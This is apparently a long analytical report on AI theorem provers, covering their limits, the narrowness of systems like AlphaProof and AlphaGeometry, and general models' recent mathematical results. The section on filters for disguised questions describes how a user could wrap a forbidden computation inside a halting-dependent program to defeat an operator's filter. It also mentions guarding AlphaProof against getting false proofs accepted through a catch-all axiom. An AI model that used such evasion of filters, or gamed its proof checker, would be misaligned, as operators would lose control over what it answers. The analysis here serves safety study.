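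In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that a set is Diophantine if and only if it is recursively enumerable. A recursively enumerable set is one whose members a program can list, even if the list never ends. Mario Carneiro's *A Lean formalization of Matiyasevič's Theorem* (2018) contains a computer-checked proof of the last and hardest step, that the power function xʸ is Diophantine. A program can list all the programs that halt by running every program a little at a time, so some polynomial equation with a parameter n has a whole-number solution exactly when program number n halts.

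Bayer, David and colleagues (2025), in *Diophantine Equations over $\mathbb Z$*, proved that every Diophantine set can be defined by an equation with only 11 integer unknowns and a degree (the highest total power in the equation) of at most about 1.7 × 10⁶³. They checked the proof with Isabelle, a system similar to Lean. They recount that in the decade before Matiyasevich's result, the logician Georg Kreisel reviewed the earlier work and thought it "not altogether plausible" that all Diophantine problems could reduce to equations of bounded size.

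Even if a prover accepted only polynomial equations in 11 unknowns, a user could still, in principle, ask it whether any given program halts. But nobody would disguise a practical question as an equation of degree 10⁶³ when a Lean statement would do.

### Proofs as programs

The Lean proof of "`q` and `p`" from "`p` and `q`", earlier in this report, is also a program that takes a pair and returns its two items in the opposite order. More generally, each statement in a logic corresponds to a type in a programming language, which describes what kind of data a program accepts and returns. Each proof of the statement corresponds to a program of that type, and simplifying the proof corresponds to running the program. Haskell Curry noticed the beginnings of this connection in 1934, and William Howard extended it in 1969. It is known as "propositions as types", which is also the title of an article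 by Philip Wadler.

Under this correspondence, a constructive proof that "if A then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, a constructive proof that every list of numbers has a sorted version is a procedure for sorting lists. So someone who wants a program can state what it should achieve, ask for a constructive proof that a suitable output exists for every input, and extract the program from the proof.

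Green did this on a very small scale. He asked QA3 to prove that for every pair of different numbers there is a pair with the same two numbers and the smaller one first. QA3's proof yielded a correct program, which returns the pair unchanged if it is already ordered and otherwise swaps the two numbers. He remarked that it is often much easier to write a test for a correct answer than a program that produces one. If a strong prover could produce large programs from such tests, anyone able to write the tests could use it as a strong programmer, including someone who wanted to attack a computer system and could specify what the attack should achieve.

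The correspondence doesn't guarantee that the extracted program will be useful. A constructive proof that every composite number has factors might correspond to a program that tries each possible factor in turn, which would take far too long on an RSA key.

### Gödel's letter and the length of proofs

Writing a problem as a theorem only helps if somebody can find the proof. In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel imagined a machine that takes a statement and a number n and determines whether the statement has a proof n symbols long (Gödel 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). Such a machine is easy to build if time doesn't matter, because it can try every string of n symbols. Gödel asked how quickly φ(n), the number of steps the best possible machine needs in the worst case, grows with n.

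If proofs use 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, far too many to try. If the number of steps φ(n) grew only in proportion to n², the machine would need a million steps times some constant. Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. He wrote that machines could then take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms", because one could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking about the problem any further.

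According to Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, the letter came to light around 1989 and can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Timetabling is in NP because a computer can quickly check a finished timetable for clashes, however hard it was to draw up. The question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

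Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete. This means the problem is in NP and a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it. The result holds even for propositional logic, which has only words such as "and", "or" and "not". So timetabling, packing crates into a lorry and finding a factor in a given range can all be quickly translated into questions about whether a short proof exists. A fast general method for finding short proofs would therefore solve all of them quickly.

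Mathematicians have proved only a surprisingly weak lower bound on the difficulty of the search. Buss confirmed Gödel's claim that φ(n) must grow at least in proportion to n, which is far below the growth that would make the search impractical. In a later talk, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Buss (2021) argued informally that the search is nevertheless hard. He reasoned that mathematical discovery is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of this difficulty lies in determining whether a reasonably short proof exists. The first premise is a judgement from experience, and sufficiently better provers could make it less convincing. But progress on the problems that mathematicians care about need not reveal a method that is fast on every problem.

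### Solvers in industry

Engineers already use logical solvers on a large scale. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can be true or false and looks for values that make the formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also involve things such as numbers and strings of text. To prove that a system has some property, engineers have the solver search for a case in which the property fails. If no such case exists, the property holds.

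Scheduling fits this form well. An exam timetable might have a variable for each statement such as "chemistry is on Monday morning", and a formula requiring that every exam has a slot and that no two exams with a student in common share one. The American communications regulator faced a problem with the same structure in 2016 and 2017, when it was buying back television broadcasting licences to free radio spectrum for mobile internet. With stations in place of exams and channels in place of slots, it had to check repeatedly whether the remaining stations would fit into fewer channels without interfering. Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Kevin Leyton-Brown built the SAT-based program that checked this each time the auction quoted a station a price. They report in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2018) that the auction raised $19.8 billion.

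Chip makers use formal methods because a faulty processor is expensive to replace. Intel relied mainly on formal verification to check the part of its Core i7 processor that carries out instructions, and dropped the usual coverage-driven testing of that part. Roope Kaivola and colleagues estimate in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009) that the work took about twenty person-years.

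In software, *Propositions as Types* lists 20,000 lines of browser plug-ins verified with the language F*, and CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. A computer-checked proof establishes that CompCert preserves a program's behaviour when translating it into instructions for the processor. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reports more than 325 bugs that Xuejun Yang and colleagues found by testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. After about six years of processor time, they could not make the then-current version of CompCert produce wrong code.

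The heaviest use is in cloud computing. Amazon Web Services' Zelkova tool turns a customer's access rules into a formula. To check whether anyone outside a company can read its files, for example, a program called a solver determines whether any request satisfies the formula. In *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), Neha Rungta of Amazon reported that use of these solvers had grown from a thousand calls a day to a billion in five years.

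In all these cases, people did the encoding. Amazon's engineers worked out how to represent permissions in logic and wrote a program that does it automatically, so the solver receives only the resulting formula. The solvers process a billion of these formulas a day and still cannot write access rules or find new uses for themselves. But they are mostly hand-written algorithms that keep nothing from one problem to the next, so they are poor evidence about neural networks, which change during training.

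### Where the premises come from

Gödel's exception for formulating the axioms seriously limits what a prover could do in the world. Every theorem about a physical system depends on premises about that system, which somebody has to supply. If the premises are false, a valid proof can lead to a false conclusion.

Green met this problem as soon as he turned to a real robot. His premises had to state what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, or QA3 couldn't infer that the other boxes hadn't moved. (John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this the frame problem.) He added a premise that pushing one object leaves the others in place, but pointed out that it was sometimes false, since the object might hit another. The floor was also uneven, the boxes slipped, and the robot had no information about how their weight was distributed. He proposed that the robot make a plan, push, back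 up, look at where the object had ended up, and plan again.

Much more careful premises can also be incomplete. Some of the bugs that Yang and colleagues had found in earlier versions of CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. Others arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was correct, but its premises did not exactly match the real processor.

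Chemistry presents a different difficulty, which is the length of the proofs. The equations of quantum mechanics describe molecules very accurately and could in principle serve as premises, but a derivation from them of how a large molecule behaves in a living cell would be impossibly long. Chemists therefore use approximations, and a theorem about an approximation is only as reliable a guide to the real molecule as the approximation is. Green saw a small version of this problem in his robot, and warned that a prover given very general premises might have to rederive a significant portion of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem.

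Nobody has adequate premises for proving that an attempt at persuasion will work. For example, no known axioms about people imply that a certain email will talk a certain employee into giving up a password. Someone could build a statistical model of employees and prove theorems about it, but the model would contain guesses, and the proof would not make those guesses more accurate. Most plans that involve markets, politics or war have the same problem.

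Encoding therefore works best for software, chips and cryptography, because people built these to exact specifications that are already close to mathematics. This makes breaking into computers one of the easier harmful uses to encode. Encoding works worst where success depends on predicting what people will do. A general AI system could write premises for a narrow prover, but the knowledge of the world would then come from the general system.

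### What a superhuman prover could not settle

The forum post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains why no program can be a completely reliable provability oracle. Suppose we had such an oracle for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. To find out whether a program halts, we could ask the oracle whether Peano arithmetic proves that the program halts. If the answer is yes, the program halts, assuming that the axioms prove only true statements of this kind. If the answer is no, the program runs forever, because if it halted, a list of its steps would prove that it did. The oracle would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this.

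A real prover, however strong, can therefore report a proof or sometimes a disproof, but it will leave some statements unsettled. When it finds neither, the statement may have no proof, the proof may be too long, or the prover may have missed it.

Some true statements have proofs that are too long for any physical machine. Buss describes a result by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák about statements of the form "no proof of up to n symbols derives a contradiction from these axioms". The usual axiom systems can prove each such statement about themselves, but the proof must have at least nᵉ symbols, where e is a fixed number above zero. Since a short expression can stand for an enormous n, a statement that fits on one line may have no proof short enough to fit in the observable universe. Stronger axioms can make the proof much shorter, as Gödel announced in 1936, but then somebody has to decide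 whether to trust them.

Other statements have no proof from the usual axioms. In 2016, Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* reported that his student Adam Yedidia had built a simple computer with 7,918 internal states that runs forever if a certain strong set of axioms is consistent. ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, cannot prove that it runs forever unless ZFC itself is inconsistent. Yedidia also built a machine with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann Hypothesis is false. Since Alpöge and Claude's proof, we know that this machine will never halt.

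We can only guess how far provers might get with such machines. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a machine with five states can take before it halts. When Aaronson wrote, researchers knew only that it was at least 47,176,870. An online collaboration has since determined its value with a computer-checked proof. Bayer and colleagues believe the project may be one of the last of its kind to finish without help from AI. Aaronson expected the tenth Busy Beaver number to be quite a challenge even for a superintelligent AI.

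A prover could surpass every human mathematician without coming near any of these limits. It might still be unable to factor an RSA key, because there may be no quick way to do it. OpenAI's recently announced disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a version of the SAT problem, is a reason not to be too sure which problems are hard. If the disproof is right, the time needed to solve that problem doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of variables, but it might still grow far too quickly for solving large problems to be practical.

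### Filters for disguised questions

Harmful questions can be written as ordinary mathematics, so an operator might want a filter to recognise and block them. Some classes of question are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case, and this limits how good such a filter can be.

Suppose W is a program whose result the operator wants to keep from users, such as a simulation of a dangerous chemical process. The filter has to block questions about any program that computes the same result as W, however different its code. A user takes some unrelated program P and writes a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, runs W. The user asks for a proof that the new program's output is greater than 100. If P halts, the new program computes the same result as W, so the filter must block the question. If P runs forever, the new program has no output, and the answer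 reveals nothing about W. A filter that always classified these questions correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such filter exists. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same is true of every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

A user who had a copy of the filter could exploit this. They could write P to run the filter on their own question and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies, running forever if the filter blocks the question and halting if the filter accepts it. The filter must then either block a harmless question or let a forbidden one through.

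This rules out a perfect filter, but a cautious filter could still block every question that it cannot show to be harmless. It would stop every disguise of this kind, along with many harmless questions. The theorem also doesn't establish how common these disguises would be, or how many of them a good but imperfect filter would catch.

With an approved list of statements, the filter no longer has to judge what a question means. It compares the submitted statement with each entry, symbol by symbol, and accepts only an exact match. If the list is finite, this comparison always ends and gives the right answer. The people who compile the list still have to judge meaning and could approve a disguised question by mistake, but they can take their time. The filter rejects everything else, including new disguised questions and harmless ones that nobody thought to include.

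The operator has to set the definitions as well as the statements. The meaning of a Lean theorem about "prime" numbers depends on how an earlier file defines "prime". If users could supply their own definitions, they could ask a different question without changing the wording of an approved statement.

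## Systems built only for proof

An approved list limits what people can ask a prover but doesn't change its skills, so it matters how narrow those skills are. Board games provide the clearest example of a superhuman system with no skills outside its task.

### One method, a network for each game

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, the program whose outer framework Yudkowsky thought might suit a prover. Given a position, AlphaZero's neural network estimates how good each move is and how the game will end. A search program uses these estimates to decide which lines of play to examine. The network's weights (its adjustable numbers) start out random, so it plays very badly at first. As AlphaZero plays against itself, training adjusts the weights so that the network's estimates better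 match the games' results and the moves the search preferred.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was better at chess than Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but trained a separate network for each. The chess network takes in a description of a chessboard and outputs estimates for chess moves. Nobody can get it to play Go or write an email, because it has no way to receive the request or produce the answer.

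The AlphaZero method has been applied well beyond chess. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) mentions that systems in the AlphaZero family have found faster algorithms for sorting and for multiplying matrices. People got these results by setting up new tasks and training systems on them, and the chess network learned nothing about sorting. A method can therefore be used in many fields while each network trained with it works in only one, so a long list of uses for a method is not evidence that a network's abilities transfer between fields.

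### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is a similar prover, but it works only on plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts, a deduction engine and a small language model. The engine is an ordinary program that applies rules of geometry and algebra until it can deduce nothing new. If it hasn't proved the theorem, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine runs again.

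Suppose the theorem is that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The model adds the midpoint of the third side. The line from that midpoint to the opposite corner divides the triangle into two smaller triangles with matching sides, so their angles match too.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model without any human proofs. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, and the engine deduced whatever followed from them. For each conclusion, the program worked backwards to find the facts its proof used. Some proofs used a point that did not appear in the conclusion, like the midpoint above, and the model learned from these cases which points are worth adding. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, of which about 9 million needed an extra point.

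The model has 151 million weights, which is very small for a language model, and a vocabulary of 757 entries made for this kind of proof. Its training data contained no English sentences. Like AlphaZero's chess network, it cannot express anything outside its subject.

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. It solved 25, compared with 10 for the best earlier program and 14 for its own engine without the model. When GPT-4, a general model, suggested the points instead, the engine solved 15.

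*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random also solved 25 of the 30 problems, and that adding them by simple hand-written rules solved 28. Much of AlphaGeometry's success may therefore come from the deduction engine and from trying many points. The system is good evidence that an AI can be very strong at one branch of mathematics and useless for everything else, but weaker evidence that a small network can acquire deep mathematical skill without learning from people.

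### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers far more of mathematics, and its training drew on far more human work. Hubert and colleagues explain that they couldn't simply copy AlphaZero, which could produce its own exercises by playing itself because every chess game starts from the same position. Mathematics has no such starting point from which all other problems follow, so a prover needs a large supply of statements to work on.

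AlphaProof's proof network has 3 billion weights. In pretraining, it went through about 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematical text roughly 50 times. The developers left out all Lean code so that the network could not memorise formal solutions to the test problems. Hubert and colleagues also call this material "a broad web corpus" at one point and give no breakdown by subject. AlphaProof started with much less general knowledge than a chatbot, but it probably had some, because programmers write code about banks, hospitals and games.

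The network then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. To supply statements for RL, a version of Google's general model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It usually produced many versions of each problem, for a total of about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time. But AlphaProof can still practice on a mistranslated problem, because it is a definite statement that can be proved or disproved.

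During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof attempts these statements with a search like AlphaZero's, with Lean commands in place of moves and the remaining goals in place of the position. Suppose the statement is that for every n there is a prime at least as large as n. The network might suggest a command that defines p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. That leaves two goals, showing that p is prime and showing that p is at least n. The search treats these separately and gives priority to the one that looks harder, because the proof needs both.

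Each command subtracts one point from the score. When a proof splits into several goals, only the longest branch counts. If one goal takes three commands and the other takes five, the score from the split onwards is −5, so training favours short proofs and splits that divide the work evenly.

Hubert and colleagues also had to guard against the shortcut discussed earlier, getting a false proof accepted. Their software temporarily closes unfinished goals with an axiom that can prove anything. They restricted access to this axiom to discourage AlphaProof from using it. They also ran every finished proof through standard Lean and checked that it relied only on the three usual axioms.

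The main RL phase used as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips provide in 20 days. The resulting system is close to the prover Yudkowsky sketched in 2021.

### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, experts translated five of the Olympiad's six problems into Lean by hand. The sixth, the only geometry problem, went to AlphaGeometry 2, which uses the architecture (the internal layout) of Gemini's network. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that it solves 84% of the geometry problems from 25 years of Olympiads, up from 54% for the original AlphaGeometry.

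Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". The public version of Gemini generated 500 possible answers to each of these problems. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth.

AlphaProof then went through RL again, this time on variants of each contest problem. Gemini and some simpler programs generated hundreds of thousands of variants per problem, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. This training took two or three days for each problem AlphaProof solved, while the contestants had nine hours in total. It solved the first and second problems, and the sixth, which only five contestants had solved. With AlphaGeometry 2's solution, the total was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

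The gains from this extra practice help show how well AlphaProof's general training transferred to individual problems. With 12 chip-hours of search per problem, AlphaProof solved 43.7% of a collection of past Olympiad problems. Large amounts of practice on variants of each problem raised this to 58.3%, so even after millions of exercises in general mathematics, AlphaProof still had a lot to learn about each hard problem.

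AlphaProof's skill is also uneven within mathematics. With the extra practice, it solved 75.7% of the past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). Skill at algebra may transfer poorly to combinatorics, but the translator was also much worse at combinatorics, so AlphaProof had worse exercises to learn from. These figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

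The blogger at Lemmata examined the proofs for signs of insight. In the second problem, AlphaProof found the same key expression as the official solutions, but a general model, o4-mini-high, could also solve the problem informally when given that expression as a hint. The proof of the sixth problem worked through a very long list of cases and, as far as the blogger could tell, established nothing general about the functions. This supports Yudkowsky's guess that memory and search can achieve a lot without deep understanding, although it is one reader's judgement of a few proofs, and AlphaProof was not superhuman.

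Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof only on mathematics. Because the network reads Lean goals and writes Lean commands, we would learn little from giving it an ordinary exam in another subject. It would be better to train it briefly on some other task, such as planning deliveries, and compare its progress with that of a copy that had no reinforcement learning on proofs. If the first network learned faster, its practice at proof would have helped it with a task outside proof.

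The proof network may well be narrow, but the complete system relied on a general model, Gemini, to translate the exercises, guess the answers and write the variants. An operator could remove it once the exercises were ready, but would then need another source of guesses and variants for the hardest problems.

### Provers built on general models

Most later developers relied even more heavily on language models. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model with 671 billion weights, more than 200 times as many as AlphaProof's network.

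The method uses general reasoning to produce training data. DeepSeek-V3 first generates a discussion of a theorem in ordinary language and an outline of the proof in Lean, with the difficult steps left blank. A smaller prover then tries to fill in the blanks. If it succeeds, the discussion and the completed proof become an example for the new prover to imitate. The new prover is then trained with RL on proofs.

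DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection drawn largely from school competitions. It solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a hard contest for North American undergraduates.

Three months later, the Chinese company ByteDance described a stronger system in *Seed-Prover* (2025). Seed-Prover, a language model specialised in Lean, proves smaller theorems, or lemmas, on the way to the main one. In its most intensive setting, it begins by writing roughly 5,000 conjectures about the problem and trying to prove or disprove each. Over several days it proves thousands of facts, and it uses a few hundred of the most promising to attempt the main theorem. Seed-Prover solved more than half of PutnamBench. Together with a separate geometry system, it also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, as many as the best general models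 solved that summer without Lean. The geometry system started from a language model pretrained on large amounts of code and mathematics.

The start-up Harmonic took its prover Aristotle beyond contest problems. According to *Aristotle* (2025), the system proved several well-known theorems that Mathlib lacked and found four false exercises in a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. *Positivity and negativity for $h$-bases for $n$* (2026) credits it with the first proofs of new results about how whole numbers can be built up as sums. One of the mathematicians involved questioned Aristotle about its arguments through a conversational interface, then wrote new proofs that used some of its methods. The product can therefore discuss mathematics in ordinary language, whether the answers come from the prover itself or from another model attached to it.

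Aristotle did less well in an outside test on geometry. *Euclean* (2026) gave it 100 problems that a program had translated into Lean. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unsettled. The other 56 were excluded because their formal statements were false or otherwise faulty.

### The strongest provers of 2026

Progress since then has been very fast. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems had reported solving all 672 problems in the current version of PutnamBench by 30 September 2026. One of them, from NEAR AI, is built on DeepSeek V4, a general model.

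Another was Aleph, from the company Logical Intelligence. The company's *Aleph prover* reports an average of about six hours and $74 per problem, with a maximum cost of $1,469. Axiom Math's AxiomProver runs several AI agents together. The company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the December 2025 contest and the other four over the following days. By early September, AxiomProver had also solved 264 theorems on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, putting it first in this public ranking on difficult theorems that mostly have known informal proofs.

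General models were not far behind. In May, Logical Intelligence published a comparison on 41 theorems from recent research papers. Its own system, Aleph, proved 14. Aristotle proved seven, as did each of OpenAI's general models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proved six each. Logical Intelligence said that these figures came from an official leaderboard.

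When a prover is a general model with added software, it is specialised only in how people use it. The model still has all its general skills, so confining it to mathematics depends entirely on controlling access.

### What proof training does to other skills

A prover such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a harder case because its developers changed the model itself. Long training on one task can make a network worse at others, so training on proofs might have erased some of the knowledge stored in DeepSeek-V3-Base.

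Ren and colleagues' main results are all mathematical. One compares the prover with DeepSeek-V3 on 15 problems from an American school competition, but the two systems had different tasks. DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answers in ordinary language, and it solved eight. The prover received the correct answers and had to prove them in Lean, and it solved six. The scores therefore don't show whether the prover had become worse at anything.

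The training gives some reason to expect that much of the models' general ability survived. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to reason in ordinary language before writing Lean, and Seed-Prover's training included hints and proofs in ordinary language. Both models therefore had to keep using language, at least for mathematics, but they did not need their knowledge of subjects like history or medicine.

We won't know how narrow DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is until someone compares it with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which would be fairly easy because both models are public. Anyone with enough computing power could briefly retrain both to answer ordinary questions, then ask them the same questions about medicine, programming and persuasion. The retraining is necessary because the prover may respond to a medical question with Lean code even if it still contains the relevant knowledge.

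Researchers have tried provers on subjects other than mathematics, but the tasks still consist of writing formal proofs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) applies Lean provers to software, and *MerLean-Prover* (2026) cites Ax-Prover, which works on quantum physics as well as mathematics. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports a score of 100% on Verina, a set of software verification problems. These results show that problems from other subjects can be encoded as formal proofs, but they do not test whether a prover could decide which program to attack or persuade an employee to install it.

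### Learning from axioms alone

If general ability comes mainly from pretraining, a developer who wanted a narrow prover could skip pretraining. AlphaGeometry shows that this can work in one small field, though it started with more than axioms. People wrote its deduction rules and algebra program, and chose the constructions that the random diagrams could use, such as the centre of the circle that touches all three sides of a triangle.

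Peano, the Stanford system described earlier, started with less help but learned only some school algebra. Neither system covers nearly as much mathematics as AlphaProof, which learned from human text, human proofs and a million human-written problems. It is not yet known whether a prover could match the best mathematicians across the whole subject without any of these.

Trinh and colleagues say that extending their approach to another branch of mathematics would require developers to write formal definitions of its objects, a generator of random starting facts, a deduction engine and a procedure for tracing proofs backwards. Designing a strong engine takes an expert in the branch, and in combinatorics even the formal definitions were at an early stage. Random generation may also work less well outside geometry, because a few random points and lines often have some interesting property, while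 random statements about whole numbers tend to be either obvious or pointless.

Starting from a language model is also much easier. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, which solved 44 of 50 Olympiad geometry problems, more than AlphaGeometry 2. It was trained on 13,000 examples, about 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2. That count leaves out the huge amount of text the underlying language model had already learned from, but a developer who can download such a model doesn't have to repeat that training. Developers may therefore keep building provers that have broad knowledge, even if proof doesn't require it, because building them without it is harder.

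### What the companies plan to do next

Few of the companies that build provers want them to stay in mathematics. Google DeepMind (2024) opened its announcement of AlphaProof by saying that artificial general intelligence with advanced mathematical reasoning has the potential to "unlock new frontiers in science and technology". Hubert and colleagues expect AlphaProof to become a collaborator for mathematicians and, by extension, for other scientists. Logical Intelligence markets Aleph for formal verification as well as for proving theorems. Harmonic stated a more modest aim for Aristotle, at least in its 2025 paper, which was to build a working research assistant for mathematicians.

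How a company expands into a new field affects whether its prover stays confined to mathematics. If the company hires engineers to describe chips in Lean and uses its existing prover to verify them, the prover's skills need not change. If it reuses the training method with a different automatic test, such as whether a program runs correctly, it gets a second system and the original prover stays as narrow as it was. But if it trains one model on proofs, programming and science together, the natural choice for a company that already starts from a language model, one network ends up with all of those skills.

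## General models that reached the top of mathematics

In July 2025, experimental general models from OpenAI and Google did better at the International Mathematical Olympiad than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together a year earlier. Less than a year later, one of OpenAI's general models settled a question that mathematicians had worked on for almost 80 years.

### The 2025 Olympiad

Forecasters had not expected language models to do so well so soon. In an essay shortly before the contest, Epoch AI, a research institute, gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three of the six problems, but only a 5% chance that one would find a clearly creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Developers who used RL to improve language models at mathematics had relied heavily on problems with short answers, because a program can mark those. But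 Olympiad graders mark the whole proof, and at the time the best general models could solve only two of the six problems from a similar American contest.

OpenAI's model then solved the first five problems, including problem 3, and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei of OpenAI described the conditions in a thread reproduced in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Like the human contestants, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), only 26 of the 630 contestants did better.

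Google's Gemini earned the same score, also writing its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. The contest's coordinators graded Gemini's proofs, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

OpenAI's model worked without tools, including Lean, so it had to judge its own reasoning. It submitted no solution to problem 6. Wei told Scientific American that recognising when the model had no solution was one of the early signs of progress, and that this ability isn't specific to mathematics.

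### General methods and special practice

Wei said the model had reached this level through general-purpose RL and more computing time per problem, not through methods specific to the task. His colleague Noam Brown contrasted it with the Go and poker programs, which researchers had spent years building to master one game each. He said the team had found ways to make language models much better at tasks that are hard to verify. Olympiad proofs are an example, since they run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, whereas every answer in one easier American contest is a whole number from 0 to 999 that a program can mark at once.

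The team hoped to use these methods outside mathematics. Wei called mathematics a good testing ground because people can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, while it is harder to agree on whether a poem is good. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, said OpenAI was already applying two parts of the work elsewhere: grading outputs that have no single right answer, and making steady progress on a hard problem for hours.

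If a training method can learn from graded prose, developers can also use it for tasks that no program can check. They could not easily have done this if the best way to train an AI mathematician had depended on a proof checker. Progress in mathematics is therefore more likely to bring progress in other fields, because the same company can apply the same method to them.

But as with AlphaZero, the fact that the method is general doesn't show that practicing proofs made this model better at anything else. OpenAI's model had broad skills because it was a language model, and the researchers' statements don't show how much it gained from proofs and how much from everything else.

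Both companies also did some special preparation. Brown said that OpenAI had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data. Google trained its version of Gemini on extra theorem-proving data and gave it good solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, OpenAI said it had optimised its model "very little" for the contest. When the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether the model was a specialist, Jerry Tworek of OpenAI replied that the company had never released a narrowly focused model and that this one would fix only some of the limitations of language models.

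The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too closely. A team's score can change greatly if its leader lets it make many attempts and submits only the best, or quietly withdraws when none is good enough. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. But his warning is more about how good the model was at mathematics than about how broad it was.

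### From contest problems to open ones

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, is harder than olympiad problems, which have known solutions that a bright teenager can find. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main general model, had scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had corrected errors in some of the problems between the two scores, but corrections cannot explain most of a rise that large.

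In the same period, general models moved on to questions with no known answer. In February 2026, OpenAI shared an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by specialists (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that another internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement, in which the number of pairs grows like n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant. This exponent falls very slowly towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The model's proof constructs arrangements that do, for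 infinitely many values of n, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the exponent can be 1.014.

OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, given it software for searching through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. The proof uses algebraic number theory, which experts had not expected to be relevant to a question about points in the plane. A model trained on a very wide range of material is well placed to make such a connection, so breadth may help in proving theorems. But this connection was entirely within mathematics, so a narrow system trained on all of mathematics and nothing else might have made it too.

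In August, OpenAI followed this with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to Willison (2026), the results came from an early version of Astra and cost less than $2,000 each at the public prices of an older model. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

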